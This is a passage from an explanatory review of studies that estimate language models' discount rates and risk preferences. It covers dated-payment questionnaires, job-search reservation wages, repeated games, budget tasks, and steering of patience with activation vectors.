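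In a second experiment, Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. They did not fit a discount function, but each larger sum implies a cutoff for the discount rate ρ. With linear utility, a chooser should wait for $100,000 if ρ is below 18%, for $300,000 if it is below 33%, and for $500,000 if it is below 40%. GPT-5.4 chose to wait for $100,000 in 63% of cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 81%, and both always chose to wait for $300,000 or $500,000. Their discount rates are therefore probably somewhat below 18% if utility is linear, or below 9% if r is 0.5.

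Position bias makes the same test useless for some other models. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose to wait 100% of the time when the prompt listed the six-month payment first and 23% of the time when it listed the ten-year payment first. Its average of 62% mostly reflects a tendency to pick the second option rather than mild patience.

### The estimates on a common scale

An exponential rate per year and a hyperbolic k per day are hard to compare, so the table converts both to the extra payment that would make waiting as good as taking the sooner payment. Because utility is linear, the extra payment for a year is also the discount over that year. The last column shows what this discount becomes if r is 0.5 and background consumption ω is zero. The GPT-4 rows for tokens use the group of languages that includes German.

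| Chooser and task | Fitted value | Extra for 30 days | Extra for a year | Discount over a year if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, tokens | ρ = 183% | 8.9% | 183% | 68% |
| GPT-4, tokens, written reasoning | ρ = 129% | 7.0% | 129% | 51% |
| GPT-4, dollars | ρ = 119% | 6.6% | 119% | 48% |
| Qwen3-4B, questionnaire | k = 0.0025 | 7.5% | 91% | 38% |
| Qwen3-8B, Gemini and Claude, questionnaire | k = 0.0016 | 4.8% | 58% | 26% |
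| Qwen3-4B, adjusted sums | k = 0.018 | 54% | 657% | 175% |
| Qwen3-8B, adjusted sums | k = 0.057 | 171% | 2,081% | 367% |
| Seven models, open question | $105 | – | 5% | 2.5% |
| People, questionnaire | k = 0.013 | 39% | 475% | 140% |
| Danish adults, price lists | ρ = 25% | 1.9% | 25% | 12% |

When GPT-4 chooses between dollar amounts, the premium it requires to wait 30 days falls between the two questionnaire estimates for later models. Goli and Singh call GPT-4 impatient, and Rios-Sialer and colleagues call the later models patient, mainly because they compare them with different people. Goli and Singh use Danish adults, who required 1.9% more to wait 30 days, while Rios-Sialer and colleagues use people who took the Kirby questionnaire, who required 39% more. GPT-4 would also have looked patient compared with the questionnaire group. The questionnaire's one-year figures are less reliable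 because they extrapolate beyond its longest delay.

Curvature could change the comparison further. If GPT-4 had an r of 0.5, its yearly discount would fall from 183% to 68%. Qwen3-8B's would be 58% with linear utility, which is almost the same given how rough both numbers are. Erdem and Ashok have some support for assuming linear utility, since most of their models priced lotteries at or near the expected value (the median model would pay $60 for a 60% chance of $100). But the experiments with people showed that curvature in lotteries can differ from curvature across dates.

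### Why patience varies so much between studies

Newer models probably differ from older ones. GPT-3.5 could not reliably choose the larger of two payments on the same date, while GPT-5.4 waits more often when the later sum is larger. The gains in consistency and competence that Fish and colleagues found also suggest a difference. But no study here gives the 2023 models and the latest ones the same questions, so we can't tell how much of the fall in estimated discount rates comes from the models themselves.

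The way researchers ask the question has at least as large an effect. Replacing fixed choices with a search that adjusts the sums to find the switching point changed k by a factor of seven for one Qwen model and 36 for another. In *EconEvals*, by contrast, 36 prompt variants barely affected the patience score. The results probably differ because rewording a prompt is a much smaller change than changing how the choices are presented. The Qwen models are also small, and small models tend to give less stable answers.

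Models' choices also depend on who they are told is deciding. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues told the Qwen models to answer the questionnaire as a heroin patient, k rose by a factor of about 1.6, close to the twofold difference between real patients and other people. With written reasoning, however, Qwen3-8B chose the later payment on 22 of the 27 questions in this role, explaining that waiting might help the patient recover. Real heroin patients discount more steeply than other people, so the model seems to have described how a patient ought to behave. In the $20,000 experiment, changing the decision-maker (an individual, a household or a committee) and the prompt's emphasis moved some models' choices by more than 20 percentage points.

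Without such a description, a model has to make its own assumptions. It may treat the question as being about a person who needs cash, about an investor, or as a textbook problem, and each reading suggests a different answer.

### Comparing the offer with a market interest rate

Someone who can borrow and save at the same interest rate should use that rate to choose between earlier and later payments, however patient she is. Brañas-Garza and colleagues raise this as a problem for discounting experiments in general. Suppose a bank pays and charges 5%, and the choice is between $100 now and $110 in a year. She should take the $110 however impatient she is, because she can borrow $104.76 against it today. If the later payment is only $103, even a very patient person should take the $100 and deposit it, since it will grow to $105. Everyone with access to this bank should therefore switch at 5%,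 whatever their ρ or r.

People usually pay a higher interest rate on loans than they earn on savings. Someone who earns 3% on savings and pays 15% on loans should take the sooner payment at any offered rate below 3% and the later one at any rate above 15%. Only her choices at rates between these two can reveal anything about her patience. If she can neither borrow nor save, her choices at any rate can reveal something about it, provided that she trusts the later payment to arrive and expects no inflation. Choices between sooner and later payments therefore often reveal more about borrowing and saving rates than about how much people prefer to consume early.

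If language models have learned to apply market rates, as suggested earlier, their answers should look like interest calculations, and the amounts in *Artificial Finance* do. The median answer for one year, $105, is $100 plus 5%. The median for ten years, $259, is what $100 becomes at 10% compound interest. The highest of the seven models' ten-year medians, $310, is within a dollar of the result at 12%, and the lowest, $150, is $100 plus ten years of simple interest at 5%. The prompt said that no calculation was needed, but these matches suggest that the models calculated interest anyway.

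The explanation fits the older models less well. Goli and Singh sorted GPT-4's written reasoning by topic and found many references to alternative investments. These references were 14% more common in the languages where GPT-4 was less patient. But in one of their examples, the later payment was 1,562 tokens after a further two years, a return of 25% a year. Few investments match that, and a ρ between 129% and 139% implies that GPT-4 would usually turn down the later payment. Qwen3-4B's financial reasoning made even less sense when it cited inflation as a reason to prefer $31 today to $85 in a week.

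Both patterns could come from the advice, common in writing on finance, that money now is worth more than money later. A model that applies this advice regardless of the amounts will reject very good offers of later money, while one that uses it to calculate will switch near an ordinary interest rate. The fitted ρ would not measure a taste for early consumption in either case.

A simple test would be to state a bank interest rate in the prompt and vary it. If a model's switching point moves from 2% to 8% when the stated rate does, the model is comparing returns. If the switching point stays at 5%, the model may be using a rate it learned in training or may have a stable preference. Questions about goods that nobody can save or resell would help distinguish these two explanations.

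The reasoning texts also suggest that some of the measured discounting is caution about risk. GPT-4 mentioned risk and uncertainty more often as the gap between payments grew. If it treats the later payment as less certain to arrive, the fitted ρ partly reflects that doubt, as it would for a person who doesn't trust the experimenter.

### When δ or β is above 1

Erdem and Ashok turned the two amounts from each model into beta–delta parameters. If X is the amount for one year and Y the amount for ten, linear utility gives

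δ = (X/Y)^(1/9) and β = 100/(δX)

The paper reports a δ above 1 for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, and a median β of 1.13 for Gemini. It interprets both results as signs of poor reasoning.

With this formula, δ can exceed 1 only if Y is smaller than X, meaning that the model gives a lower amount for waiting ten years than for waiting one. In the published summary statistics, no model's median was above $110 for one year or below $150 for ten years, which gives a δ of at most 0.97. Unless the answers combined very unusually within individual runs, the reported values above 1 probably come from a calculation mistake.

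Gemini's β of 1.13 is easier to reproduce. The next table applies the formulas to several pairs of answers, including the overall medians of $200 and $1,000.

| One year | Ten years | A rule that would produce the answers | δ | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $110 | $259 | 10% compound interest | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| $105 | $259 | 5% for one year, 10% compound for ten | 0.90 | 1.05 |
| $105 | $150 | 5% simple interest | 0.96 | 0.99 |
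| $100 | $300 | nothing extra for one year, triple for ten | 0.89 | 1.13 |
| $200 | $1,000 | double for one year, ten times for ten | 0.84 | 0.60 |

Answers of $100 and $300 give exactly the β reported for Gemini. Taken literally, a β of 1.13 means the model gives everything after today 13% more weight than an exponential discounter would. A simpler explanation is that it asked for no extra money to wait one year but a substantial amount to wait ten. The formula has only two parameters, so any difference between the yearly rates for short and long waits changes β, whatever its cause. In the second row, β is above 1 only because the chooser uses a deposit rate for one year and something closer to a stock-market return for ten.

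Small changes in the answers can also move β across 1. If Gemini had asked for $113 instead of $100 for one year, β would have been 0.99. Models often give round numbers, so an estimate this close to 1 is little evidence of taste. Utility curvature cannot explain Gemini's β being above 1, because correcting for curvature never moves β past 1. With r at 0.5, Gemini's β would still be 1.06.

Choices between two payments can produce the same anomaly without any formula for β or δ. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, let Qwen3 models reason before choosing between payments that differed in delay and size, and fitted

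ln[P(later)/P(sooner)] = a₀ + a₁d + a₂q

where d is the gap between the two dates and q is the extra payment for waiting, as a share of the sooner one. The model is indifferent when q = −(a₀ + a₁d)/a₂. If the sooner payment is immediate, a hyperbolic discounter with linear utility needs an extra payment of kd, so hyperbolic discounting is the special case in which a₀ is zero and k equals −a₁/a₂.

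For Qwen3-8B, the extra payment needed for indifference rose with the delay, as any discount function predicts. For Qwen3-4B, it fell as the delay grew. A beta–delta fit to such choices would give a δ above 1, and also a β below 1 if the shortest waits still required some extra payment. Qwen3-4B probably does not combine delay and amount in a sensible way, so reporting the δ as extreme patience would be misleading. Averaging more answers would not fix this, because the pattern is systematic.

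Someone who is afraid of spending money too quickly might really prefer to receive it next year, and would show this by choosing the later of two equal payments. Rios-Sialer and colleagues recorded such a choice when Qwen3-8B, playing a heroin patient, took $54 in 117 days over $54 today and said that the delay might help with impulse control. Here the preference came from the role. Asking a model the same question without a role would show whether a δ above 1 reflects any real preference for later payment.

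Estimating β requires questions with a front-end delay, where even the sooner payment is in the future, and matching questions where the sooner payment is immediate. Goli and Singh deliberately placed the sooner payment a month away, and the choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years also has a front-end delay. Neither design includes matching questions with an immediate payment, so neither can estimate β. The sooner payment is always immediate in the Kirby questionnaire, the experiment by Ross and colleagues and the two questions in *Artificial Finance*, so these designs cannot estimate β either.

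Asking Gemini how much money in two years it would accept in place of $100 in one year would have been enough to check its result. With β = 1.13 and δ = 0.89, the answer should be about $113. If Gemini answered $100 again, the β of 1.13 would come from requiring no extra money for any one-year wait, not from treating the present differently from later dates.

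## Discount factors inferred from job search and repeated games

A language model asked about delayed money may calculate interest. Researchers can instead give it a decision in which waiting can lead to a better outcome but nobody offers a dated sum, then estimate the discount factor that would explain its choices. Economists have long done this with unemployed workers, who can turn down a job in the hope of a better one.

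### The reservation wage

In the economist John McCall's 1970 job search model, an unemployed worker receives one job offer per period. As the textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024) presents it, she can accept the offer and earn its wage permanently, or reject it, collect an unemployment benefit B and draw a new offer next period.

With linear utility and a discount factor of δ per period, accepting a wage w is worth w/(1−δ). Rejecting it is worth B now, plus δ times the expected value of facing the next offer. She therefore accepts any wage above a reservation wage w*, at which the two are equal:

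w* = (1−δ)B + δ × E[max(w, w*)]

The last term is the average next offer, counting any offer she would reject as w*. A more patient worker puts more weight on this term, so her reservation wage is higher.

Suppose wages are uniform between 0 and 1 and there is no benefit. The next offer is below w* with probability w*, and offers above w* average (1+w*)/2. The expectation is then (1+w*²)/2, and solving the resulting quadratic equation gives

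w* = [1 − √(1−δ²)] / δ

With δ = 0.9, the reservation wage is 0.63. An analyst who observes w* can reverse the calculation with δ = 2w*/(1+w*²).

Ignoring utility curvature biases the estimated discount factor here too, as it does with dated payments. If utility is the square root of the wage (r = 0.5), a very good job is only slightly better than a decent one, so holding out for it is less attractive. The same δ of 0.9 then gives a reservation wage of 0.50. An analyst who assumes linear utility would infer δ = 0.80 from that wage, a discount rate of 25% per period instead of 11%.

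| True δ | w* with linear utility | w* with square-root utility | δ inferred from the previous column if the analyst assumes linear utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

Varying the benefit can show that the analyst was wrong to assume linear utility. If B rises from 0 to 0.25, the worker with square-root utility and δ = 0.9 raises her reservation wage to 0.65, and the analyst's estimate of δ rises to 0.87. An estimate that rises with the benefit is therefore a sign of curvature.

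### Eight language models look for work

Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, gave this problem to eight open-weight models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. The basic prompt describes a worker who receives a job offer every day. It states the benefit, the mean and standard deviation of wages, the current offer and a fixed probability p of dying each day. Many models recognised McCall's problem, so two other prompts describe the same decision as selling a good or a financial asset.

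Each experiment varied the offer and kept the benefit, the wage distribution and p fixed. Cook and colleagues treated the answers as showing a reservation wage if they passed three tests. A switch at some wage had to fit the answers better than a constant acceptance rate, the model had to accept more often above the switch than below it, and the model had to make the wrong choice less than half the time on each side. They then searched for a δ that would make this reservation wage optimal, assuming linear utility.

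The table shows how many experiments passed each stage and how the estimated δ changed when the prompt described a job search instead of an asset sale.

| Model | Weights | Reservation wages found | Of these, with a matching δ | Change in δ with the job-search prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 1,080 | 874 (81%) | +0.24 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 24 billion | 1,030 | 736 (71%) | +0.46 |
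| Mistral Small 3.2 | 24 billion | 1,044 | 626 (60%) | +0.15 |
| Phi 4 | 14 billion | 1,029 | 700 (68%) | −0.38 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 14 billion | 758 | 324 (43%) | +0.20 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 14 billion | 618 | 273 (44%) | 0.00 |
| OLMo 2 | 13 billion | 226 | 186 (82%) | −0.52 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 7 billion | 134 | – | – |

The larger models generally behaved more coherently. Mistral v0.3, the smallest, accepted almost every offer, and its choices essentially never fitted the theory. Both versions of Phi 4 with extra training in reasoning did worse than the ordinary one.

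Many of the reservation wages without a matching δ were below the benefit. Even someone who ignores the future should reject such wages, so accepting them would imply a δ below zero. Leaving these cases out removes the lowest values of δ and makes the models look more patient on average than they were.

In the remaining cases, the average δ ranged from about 0.2 to 0.8, depending on the model and prompt. For a given model and prompt, δ typically had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3 across experiments, although a stable preference should give about the same value in each.

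These numbers are very low for a daily discount factor. With δ = 0.8, income a week away has only 21% of the weight of income today. An annual discount rate of 25% corresponds to a daily δ of 0.9994. On Rios-Sialer and colleagues' questionnaire, three of the four models put a weight of 0.998 on money one day away. The two studies tested different models, but a gap this large suggests that they also measured different things.

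### Impatience or a rule of thumb

All three prompts tell the model to maximise its total income or score. A model that followed this instruction would have a δ of 1, apart from any discounting for the chance of dying. A lower estimate therefore shows how far the model's choices depart from the instruction, which they could do without any preference for early income.

The chance of dying, p, makes the estimates harder to interpret because it reduces the effective discount factor to δ(1−p). If the published averages refer to this combined factor, part of the apparent impatience is a proper response to the stated risk. But the models' choices seem not to have reflected this risk. A higher p should lower the reservation wage, but in Cook and colleagues' regressions it did not significantly lower it for any of the eight models.

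A model that accepts any wage above the average, without considering the future, could produce much of this. In the uniform example its reservation wage is 0.50, so the analyst infers a δ of 0.80 with no benefit and 0.67 with a benefit of 0.25. The inferred δ falls as the benefit rises, which is the opposite of what curvature produces. It rises with the average wage, because the reservation wage moves further above the benefit.

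In the regressions, the estimated δ fell significantly as the benefit rose for four of the seven models with estimates, and it rose with the average wage for six. Gemma 3 showed neither pattern, though its δ was 0.26 lower when the benefit exceeded the average wage. The rule also implies a lower δ when wages are more spread out, but the regressions show no clear sign of that.

Cook and colleagues suggest that the job-search prompt changes δ because the language models draw on what they know about McCall's model. That knowledge would explain why δ rose for four models, if they remembered that the optimal strategy is to hold out for a good wage, but it is harder to see why it would make Phi 4 and OLMo 2 accept worse offers.

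Attempts to change δ directly had mixed results. Differences between personas explained at most 6% of the variation for any model, including Gemma 3, whose generosity in a money-sharing game had depended strongly on its persona. The team also used control vectors, which capture how a model's internal activity differs between prompts that contrast in one trait. Adding a vector for risk tolerance while Phi 4 was answering moved its δ over a wide range, up to about 0.85, but had no effect on Gemma 3. Vectors for patience and risk tolerance worked about equally well, so these interventions don't show which of the two traits the estimated δ reflects.

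Reservation wages are an uncertain guide to patience even in people. In *Job Search and Impatience*, DellaVigna and Paserman (2004) compared several measures of workers' impatience with their behaviour in two large surveys that followed people over time. More impatient workers searched less and stayed unemployed longer, but their reservation wages were unrelated to impatience. Paserman separately fitted a complete job-search model to data on workers and found substantial hyperbolic discounting, especially among those with low and medium wages.

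### Patience in repeated games

Researchers can also infer δ from repeated games. If a partner copies the player's previous move, being generous lowers the player's payoff now and raises it later, so a player who gives little weight to the future should be less generous.

Researchers can also state the discount factor instead of inferring it. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) had language models play a game in which one player can pay to help another, with a discount factor of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.99. Most models, especially those trained for reasoning, cooperated more when the discount factor was higher. These models can therefore use a discount factor they are given, but this doesn't show how much weight they would put on the future without one.

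Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, inferred that weight from three games. In each one, a language model and a scripted partner play for one to five rounds, receive ten tokens per round and choose a number from 0 to 10:

- In the public goods game, the number is a contribution that returns less than a token to the contributor for each token given, but more than a token to the two players together.
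- In the collective-risk game, the players may lose part of the tokens they keep if their joint contribution is too small.
- In the common-pool game, the number is the effort put into harvesting a shared resource, which regrows but collapses if the players take too much.

The prompt states the partner's rule, so the model does not have to predict how the partner will react. The researchers tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, each without a persona and with 24 personas that specified what to care about. For each combination of model, persona and game, they ran 500 scenarios, 100 of them ten times each.

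### Separating a low δ from a failure to plan

Suppose giving up 3 tokens now brings back 5 in the next round. Someone who discounts the future should give if 5δ is above 3, so a refusal suggests that δ is below 0.6. But a perfectly patient player who considers only the current round would also refuse, and would make the same choices as a player who gives the future no weight (δ = 0).

Abels and colleagues separate them by assuming that discounting applies to every decision, while failures to plan occur in only some. The value of an action a to a player who looks ahead, and to one who doesn't, is

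Q_plan(a) = E[ΔU + δV_next], Q_now(a) = E[ΔU]

where ΔU is the change in utility in this round and V_next is the value of the best choices in later rounds. Utility is a weighted sum of the player's own payoff, the partner's payoff, the gap between the two and an environmental outcome. The probability of choosing a is

P(a) = (1−ℓ) × [(1−φ)P_plan(a) + φP_now(a)] + ℓ/11

Here φ is the share of decisions made without looking ahead, and ℓ is the share of lapses, in which the player picks one of the 11 numbers at random. P_plan and P_now are softmax probabilities with scale κ. Each also includes a bonus or penalty for repeating the previous action. (The paper writes ω for φ and β for κ.)

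Varying the size of the later reward distinguishes δ from φ. The next table compares two players with κ = 1 and no lapses or repetition. Giving always costs 3 tokens.

| Returned next round | Chance of giving, δ = 0.52, always looks ahead | Chance of giving, δ = 1, looks ahead 42% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 40% | 40% |
| 10 tokens | 90% | 45% |
| 20 tokens | 99.9% | 45% |

Only the last two rows can separate the players. A large enough future reward persuades a player who discounts it, but not one who fails to look ahead. Longer delays also help, because discounting reduces the weight on a reward with every extra round, while the share of decisions made without planning stays the same.

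The same idea could apply to job search. In the uniform example, a worker with δ = 0.9 who looks ahead half the time would accept every wage above 0.63 and half of those below it. A worker with a lower δ who always looks ahead would switch from rejecting every offer to accepting every offer at a single, lower wage. Fitting a single switching point, as Cook and colleagues did, treats the first worker's mixed choices below 0.63 as random mistakes.

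Even with this model, many choices can't help estimate δ. In the final round, there are no later payoffs to discount. In the public goods game, a partner who contributes a fixed amount doesn't react to the language model's choices, so a player who cares only about their own payoff should make the same choice with any δ. Only scenarios in which a choice affects later rounds are informative, and none lasts more than five rounds.

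Abels and colleagues used Bayesian estimation, which combines the choices with a prior distribution for each parameter, so the estimates depend on the priors when the data are uninformative. Their priors favour patient players who plan ahead, with means of 0.8 for δ and 0.2 for both φ and lapses. They acknowledge that fitting all the parameters together doesn't guarantee a unique separation of preferences from decision-making. They report preference weights and predictions but not the fitted values of δ, so their discount factors can't be compared with the 0.2 to 0.8 inferred from job search.

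### Predicting one game from another

The full model predicted choices in new scenarios better than a model that assumed almost error-free planning with δ = 1. The second model leaves out discounting, short-sighted planning, repetition and lapses, so the comparison does not show whether discounting itself improves the predictions.

Abels and colleagues then used all the parameters fitted in one game, without refitting, to predict choices in another. They compared the results with a benchmark player who plans perfectly and has exactly the preferences in the persona's instructions. The transferred model usually predicted the chosen number at least as accurately as the benchmark, but it did slightly worse in a few cases, such as predicting Muse's public goods choices from its common-pool choices. Parameters fitted in the collective-risk game gave the best predictions for the other two games.

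Only some parts of the fitted model therefore carry over. Personas told to care only about the environment had an average environmental weight of 0.99 in the collective-risk game, 0.88 in the public goods game and 0.42 in the common-pool game. Each game also had only one wording, and changing the wording in the job-search experiments moved δ by as much as 0.5.

Standard preference tests predicted the models' choices in the games less well. Abels and colleagues gave the models 15 such tests, mostly one-off decisions about dividing tokens with another person or giving them to an environmental cause. Without a persona, all three models valued the other person's payoff about as much as their own in the tests, but gave it almost no weight in the games. In the final round of every game, they earned more for themselves than the tests predicted. Discounting and poor planning can't explain this gap,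 because nothing follows the final round.

None of the 15 tests included a choice between earlier and later payments, so it is still untested whether a δ estimated from dated payments predicts how a model behaves in a repeated game.

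## Risk and time preferences measured in the same language model

To correct a language model's discount rate for utility curvature, a researcher needs that model's choices over both gambles and dated payments, preferably fitted together, as Andersen and colleagues did for Danish adults. As of December 2026, no published language-model study appears to have fitted both with a single likelihood. Ross and colleagues gave GPT-4 both kinds of question, but their time formula, x/(1+kd), is linear in money, so their discount estimate didn't account for the curvature found in the gambles. Goli and Singh applied the Danish study's choice rule only to delay choices.

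Reporting the curvature and discount rate estimates side by side doesn't solve the problem. As earlier sections showed, when two choosers differ in curvature, correcting their discount rates for it can reverse which one appears more patient.

### Budgets over two assets and two dates

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used the same format to test risk and time preferences in GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT. In the risk tasks, the model divided 100 points between two assets, only one of which would pay, with equal chances. In the time tasks, a version of the convex time budget, it divided points between cash today and a cheque for one month later. Each point was worth between $0.10 and $1, depending on the option and the task. In two other sets of tasks, the model divided points between the chooser and a stranger, and between meat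 and tomatoes.

Each set had 25 tasks, and the researchers ran it 100 times at temperature zero. They also recruited 347 Americans and assigned each to the basic version or to one of two variants that changed how the prompt presented the options.

Chen and colleagues first checked whether any well-behaved utility function could have produced all 25 choices in a set. Their score, the critical cost efficiency index, is 1 if such a function exists. A score of 0.95 means that the analyst must allow for waste of up to 5% of the budget to treat the choices as consistent. The table gives the average scores. The human scores come from the basic version.

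| Points divided between | GPT-3.5 | People | GPT-3.5, returns reworded | GPT-3.5, 11 listed options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two assets | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Two dates | 0.997 | 0.985 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Two people | 0.997 | 0.967 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat and tomatoes | 0.999 | 0.963 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

In the basic version, GPT-3.5 was fully consistent in 95 of 100 runs with assets and 89 with dates. This is a demanding standard, since 99.9% of simulated choosers who split their points at random contradicted themselves. But consistency fell when the prompt gave the number of points needed for one dollar instead of the dollars per point, although the budgets were the same. It also fell when GPT-3.5 had to pick one of 11 listed splits, a format that could let a model answer with a single letter. Chen and colleagues did not estimate preferences in either variant because the choices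 were too inconsistent.

For the basic version, they fitted

U = a × u(x₁) + (1−a) × u(x₂)

where u is CRRA utility and a is the weight on x₁. For assets, x₁ is the larger of the two possible payoffs, and for dates it is the payment today. The function for people and foods has a slightly different form that implies the same choices. (The paper writes α for a and ρ for 1−r.) These are the pooled estimates:

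| Points divided between | a is the weight on | GPT-3.5: a | GPT-3.5: r | People: a | People: r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two assets | the better outcome | 0.508 | 0.512 | 0.618 | 0.665 |
| Two dates | today | 0.504 | 0.534 | 0.513 | 0.019 |
| Two people | oneself | 0.512 | 0.480 | 0.735 | 0.670 |
| Meat and tomatoes | meat | 0.501 | 0.509 | 0.583 | 0.614 |

With both tasks now in the same format, people again had substantial utility curvature over gambles and almost none over time. GPT-3.5 had nearly the same r in both tasks, which seems at first to support using its lottery curvature to correct its discount rate.

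The time budgets do separate curvature from the weight on today, because r determines how strongly the split responds to the returns. They cannot divide that weight between present bias and ordinary discounting, because every budget uses the same two dates. The estimate implies that

βδ^(1/12) = (1−0.504)/0.504 = 0.984

The monthly weight fits β = 1 with a yearly discount rate of 21%, β = 0.99 with a rate of 7%, or β = 0.984 with no discounting at all. Separating β from the discount rate would require a second set of budgets with a front-end delay. Even with β fixed at 1, the weight's standard error of 0.003 allows a yearly rate from about −9% to 61%, because converting a monthly weight to a yearly rate magnifies the error.

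In a later column, *The emergence of economic rationality of GPT*, Chen and Liu (2025) describe GPT as more patient than people. The pooled estimates don't establish this, because the people's weight on today has a standard error of 2.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. People's utility was nearly linear, so they put almost everything on whichever date paid more. Because the returns often differed by a factor of two or more, few budgets could reveal a monthly discount of a few percent. Individual estimates of the weight on today do average higher for people (0.547) than for GPT (0.504), but someone who never splits the points reveals only a range for this weight.

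### A rule of thumb with an r of 0.5

GPT-3.5 has an r of about 0.5 for gambles, dates, people and tomatoes alike, which is suspicious. Suppose a point returns M dollars on one side and N on the other, and the two sides have equal weight. The best split of points, n₁ and n₂, then satisfies

n₁/n₂ = (M/N)^((1−r)/r)

When r is 0.5, the exponent is 1, so the chooser divides the points in proportion to the returns. If the returns are $0.80 and $0.20, she puts 80 points on the first and 20 on the second. A model could follow this rule without considering risk or delay and still get a perfect consistency score, because its choices would be exactly those of a CRRA chooser with r = 0.5.

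The replies Chen and colleagues print from their comprehension questions fit this explanation. With returns of $0.80 and $0.20, GPT-3.5 proposed 80 points for itself and 20 for the stranger, and in the time version 75 points for today and 25 for later. When the prompt expressed the same returns as points per dollar, it proposed 40 for today and 60 for later, even though the later points had a much lower return. They suspect that equal splits are common in the training text and that GPT-3.5 falls back on them when the wording is unfamiliar.

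Adding a fixed payment to both dates would distinguish the proportional rule from a preference. Suppose the chooser receives a fixed $20 on each date, and a point returns $0.80 today or $0.40 in a month. Someone with r = 0.5 and no discounting should put 92 points on today, since the $20 already protects her against having nothing later, while the rule would still put 67 there.

GPT-4 may have used something close to the same rule. In *Learning to Be Homo Economicus*, Kim, Kovach and colleagues (2024) gave the model the asset budgets, but no time budgets, at a temperature of 0.5. When the prompt told it to act as a human decision maker, its consistency score was 0.998 and its average r was 0.59. When it made recommendations for customers, the figures were 1.000 and 0.65. The human average r was 3.26, but a few extreme values made it that high, since three quarters of the participants were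 below 0.95.

GPT-4 also gave slightly too much weight to the better outcome, which Kim and colleagues call elation seeking, while people gave more weight to the worse one. When GPT-4 was the decision maker, its average parameters imply a weight of 0.53 on the better outcome. A chooser with this weight and an r of 0.59 would put 65 of 100 points into an asset that returns $0.90 when the other returns $0.50, and the proportional rule would put in 64. The two predictions differ by a few points at other returns, but a modest error in following the rule could be mistaken for elation seeking.

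Kim and colleagues also gave GPT-4 examples of choices made by simulated customers with known preferences, then estimated curvature, r, from its recommendations to those customers. One example had no effect. As the number of examples rose to 175, the recommendations followed the customers' r more closely, but they hardly reflected the customers' weights on the better outcome. Past choices included in a prompt can therefore change the r that an analyst estimates.

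### Pushing a model towards risk aversion

Changing a model's risk or time preferences internally and measuring the other can show whether one affects the other. Asking the model questions shows only whether the two are correlated. Researchers make the internal change by steering, which means adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity while it processes a prompt. Cook and colleagues did this with control vectors in the job-search experiments.

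In *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs*, Leng and Nguyen (2025) trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on pairs of prompts that elicit risk-averse and risk-seeking answers. The probe gave a single axis, and the activity's position along it reliably ordered the models' lottery choices. Shifting the activity slightly along this axis changed the choices as intended. Shifting a model towards risk aversion also raised the discount rate implied by its choices, and shifting it towards risk seeking lowered the rate. The effect on how models shared money with another person was weak and varied between models.

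More risk-averse people tend to be more patient, but the models showed the opposite pattern. In a talk about this work, Leng (2026) suggests that risk and patience are linked differently inside language models than in people.

Utility curvature alone could produce the same result, because assuming linear utility multiplies the estimated logarithmic discount rate by 1/(1−r). A push towards risk aversion raises r. If the same utility function applies to dated payments, the estimated rate rises too, even though the true rate, ρ, has not changed. If ρ is 10%, raising r from 0 to 0.5 raises the estimate from 10% to 21%, and lowering r to −0.2 reduces it to 8%. This could also explain the contrast with people, for whom the effect should be much weaker because their utility over time is close to linear, whatever the curvature of their utility over lotteries.

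A test that removes curvature would compare chances of winning the same prize on different dates. Suppose a model finds a 50% chance of $100 now as good as a chance q of $100 in a year. With expected utility and no present bias,

0.5 × u(100) = δ × q × u(100)

The utility of $100 cancels, so q = 0.5 × (1+ρ) for any r. The same happens with any background consumption ω that is equal on both dates. The table shows how steering would affect answers to the two kinds of question.

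| Effect of steering | r | ρ | Amount in a year as good as $100 now | Chance of $100 in a year as good as a 50% chance now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10% | $110 | 55% |
| Less curvature | −0.2 | 10% | $108 | 55% |
| More curvature | 0.5 | 10% | $121 | 55% |
| More discounting | 0 | 21% | $121 | 60.5% |

The question about chances can distinguish the last two rows, which the question about amounts can't. This assumes that steering doesn't change probability weighting, which the researcher would have to check with gambles at a single date. The cause of a rise in q would still be unclear, because a model steered towards caution may just treat later payments as less likely to arrive.

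If steering raises the lottery r from 0.2 to 0.5, shared curvature should multiply the logarithmic discount rate by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. Shared curvature alone would not explain a much larger increase.

### Steering patience directly

Two teams have steered time preference itself. In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Mráz and Shenk (2026) steered Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched off. They took 400 questions, each with a short-term answer (such as what a team can deliver in 30 days) and a long-term answer (such as what position it wants in ten years). They used the difference between the model's average internal activity on the two kinds of answer as a direction, which they added to or subtracted from that activity while the model answered questions about money.

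Each question offered the model a sum now or a sum up to 100 times as large after a delay of one hour to ten years. Mráz and Shenk estimated the ratio of the later sum to the immediate one at which the model was indifferent between them, and averaged this ratio over the 12 delays. The average was 2.67 without steering. The strongest steering towards the short term raised it to 8.34, and the strongest steering towards the long term lowered it to 1.12. Steering in random directions at the same strength had smaller effects with no consistent sign. These interventions were large, about a third to two thirds the size of the model's normal activity at the steered layers.

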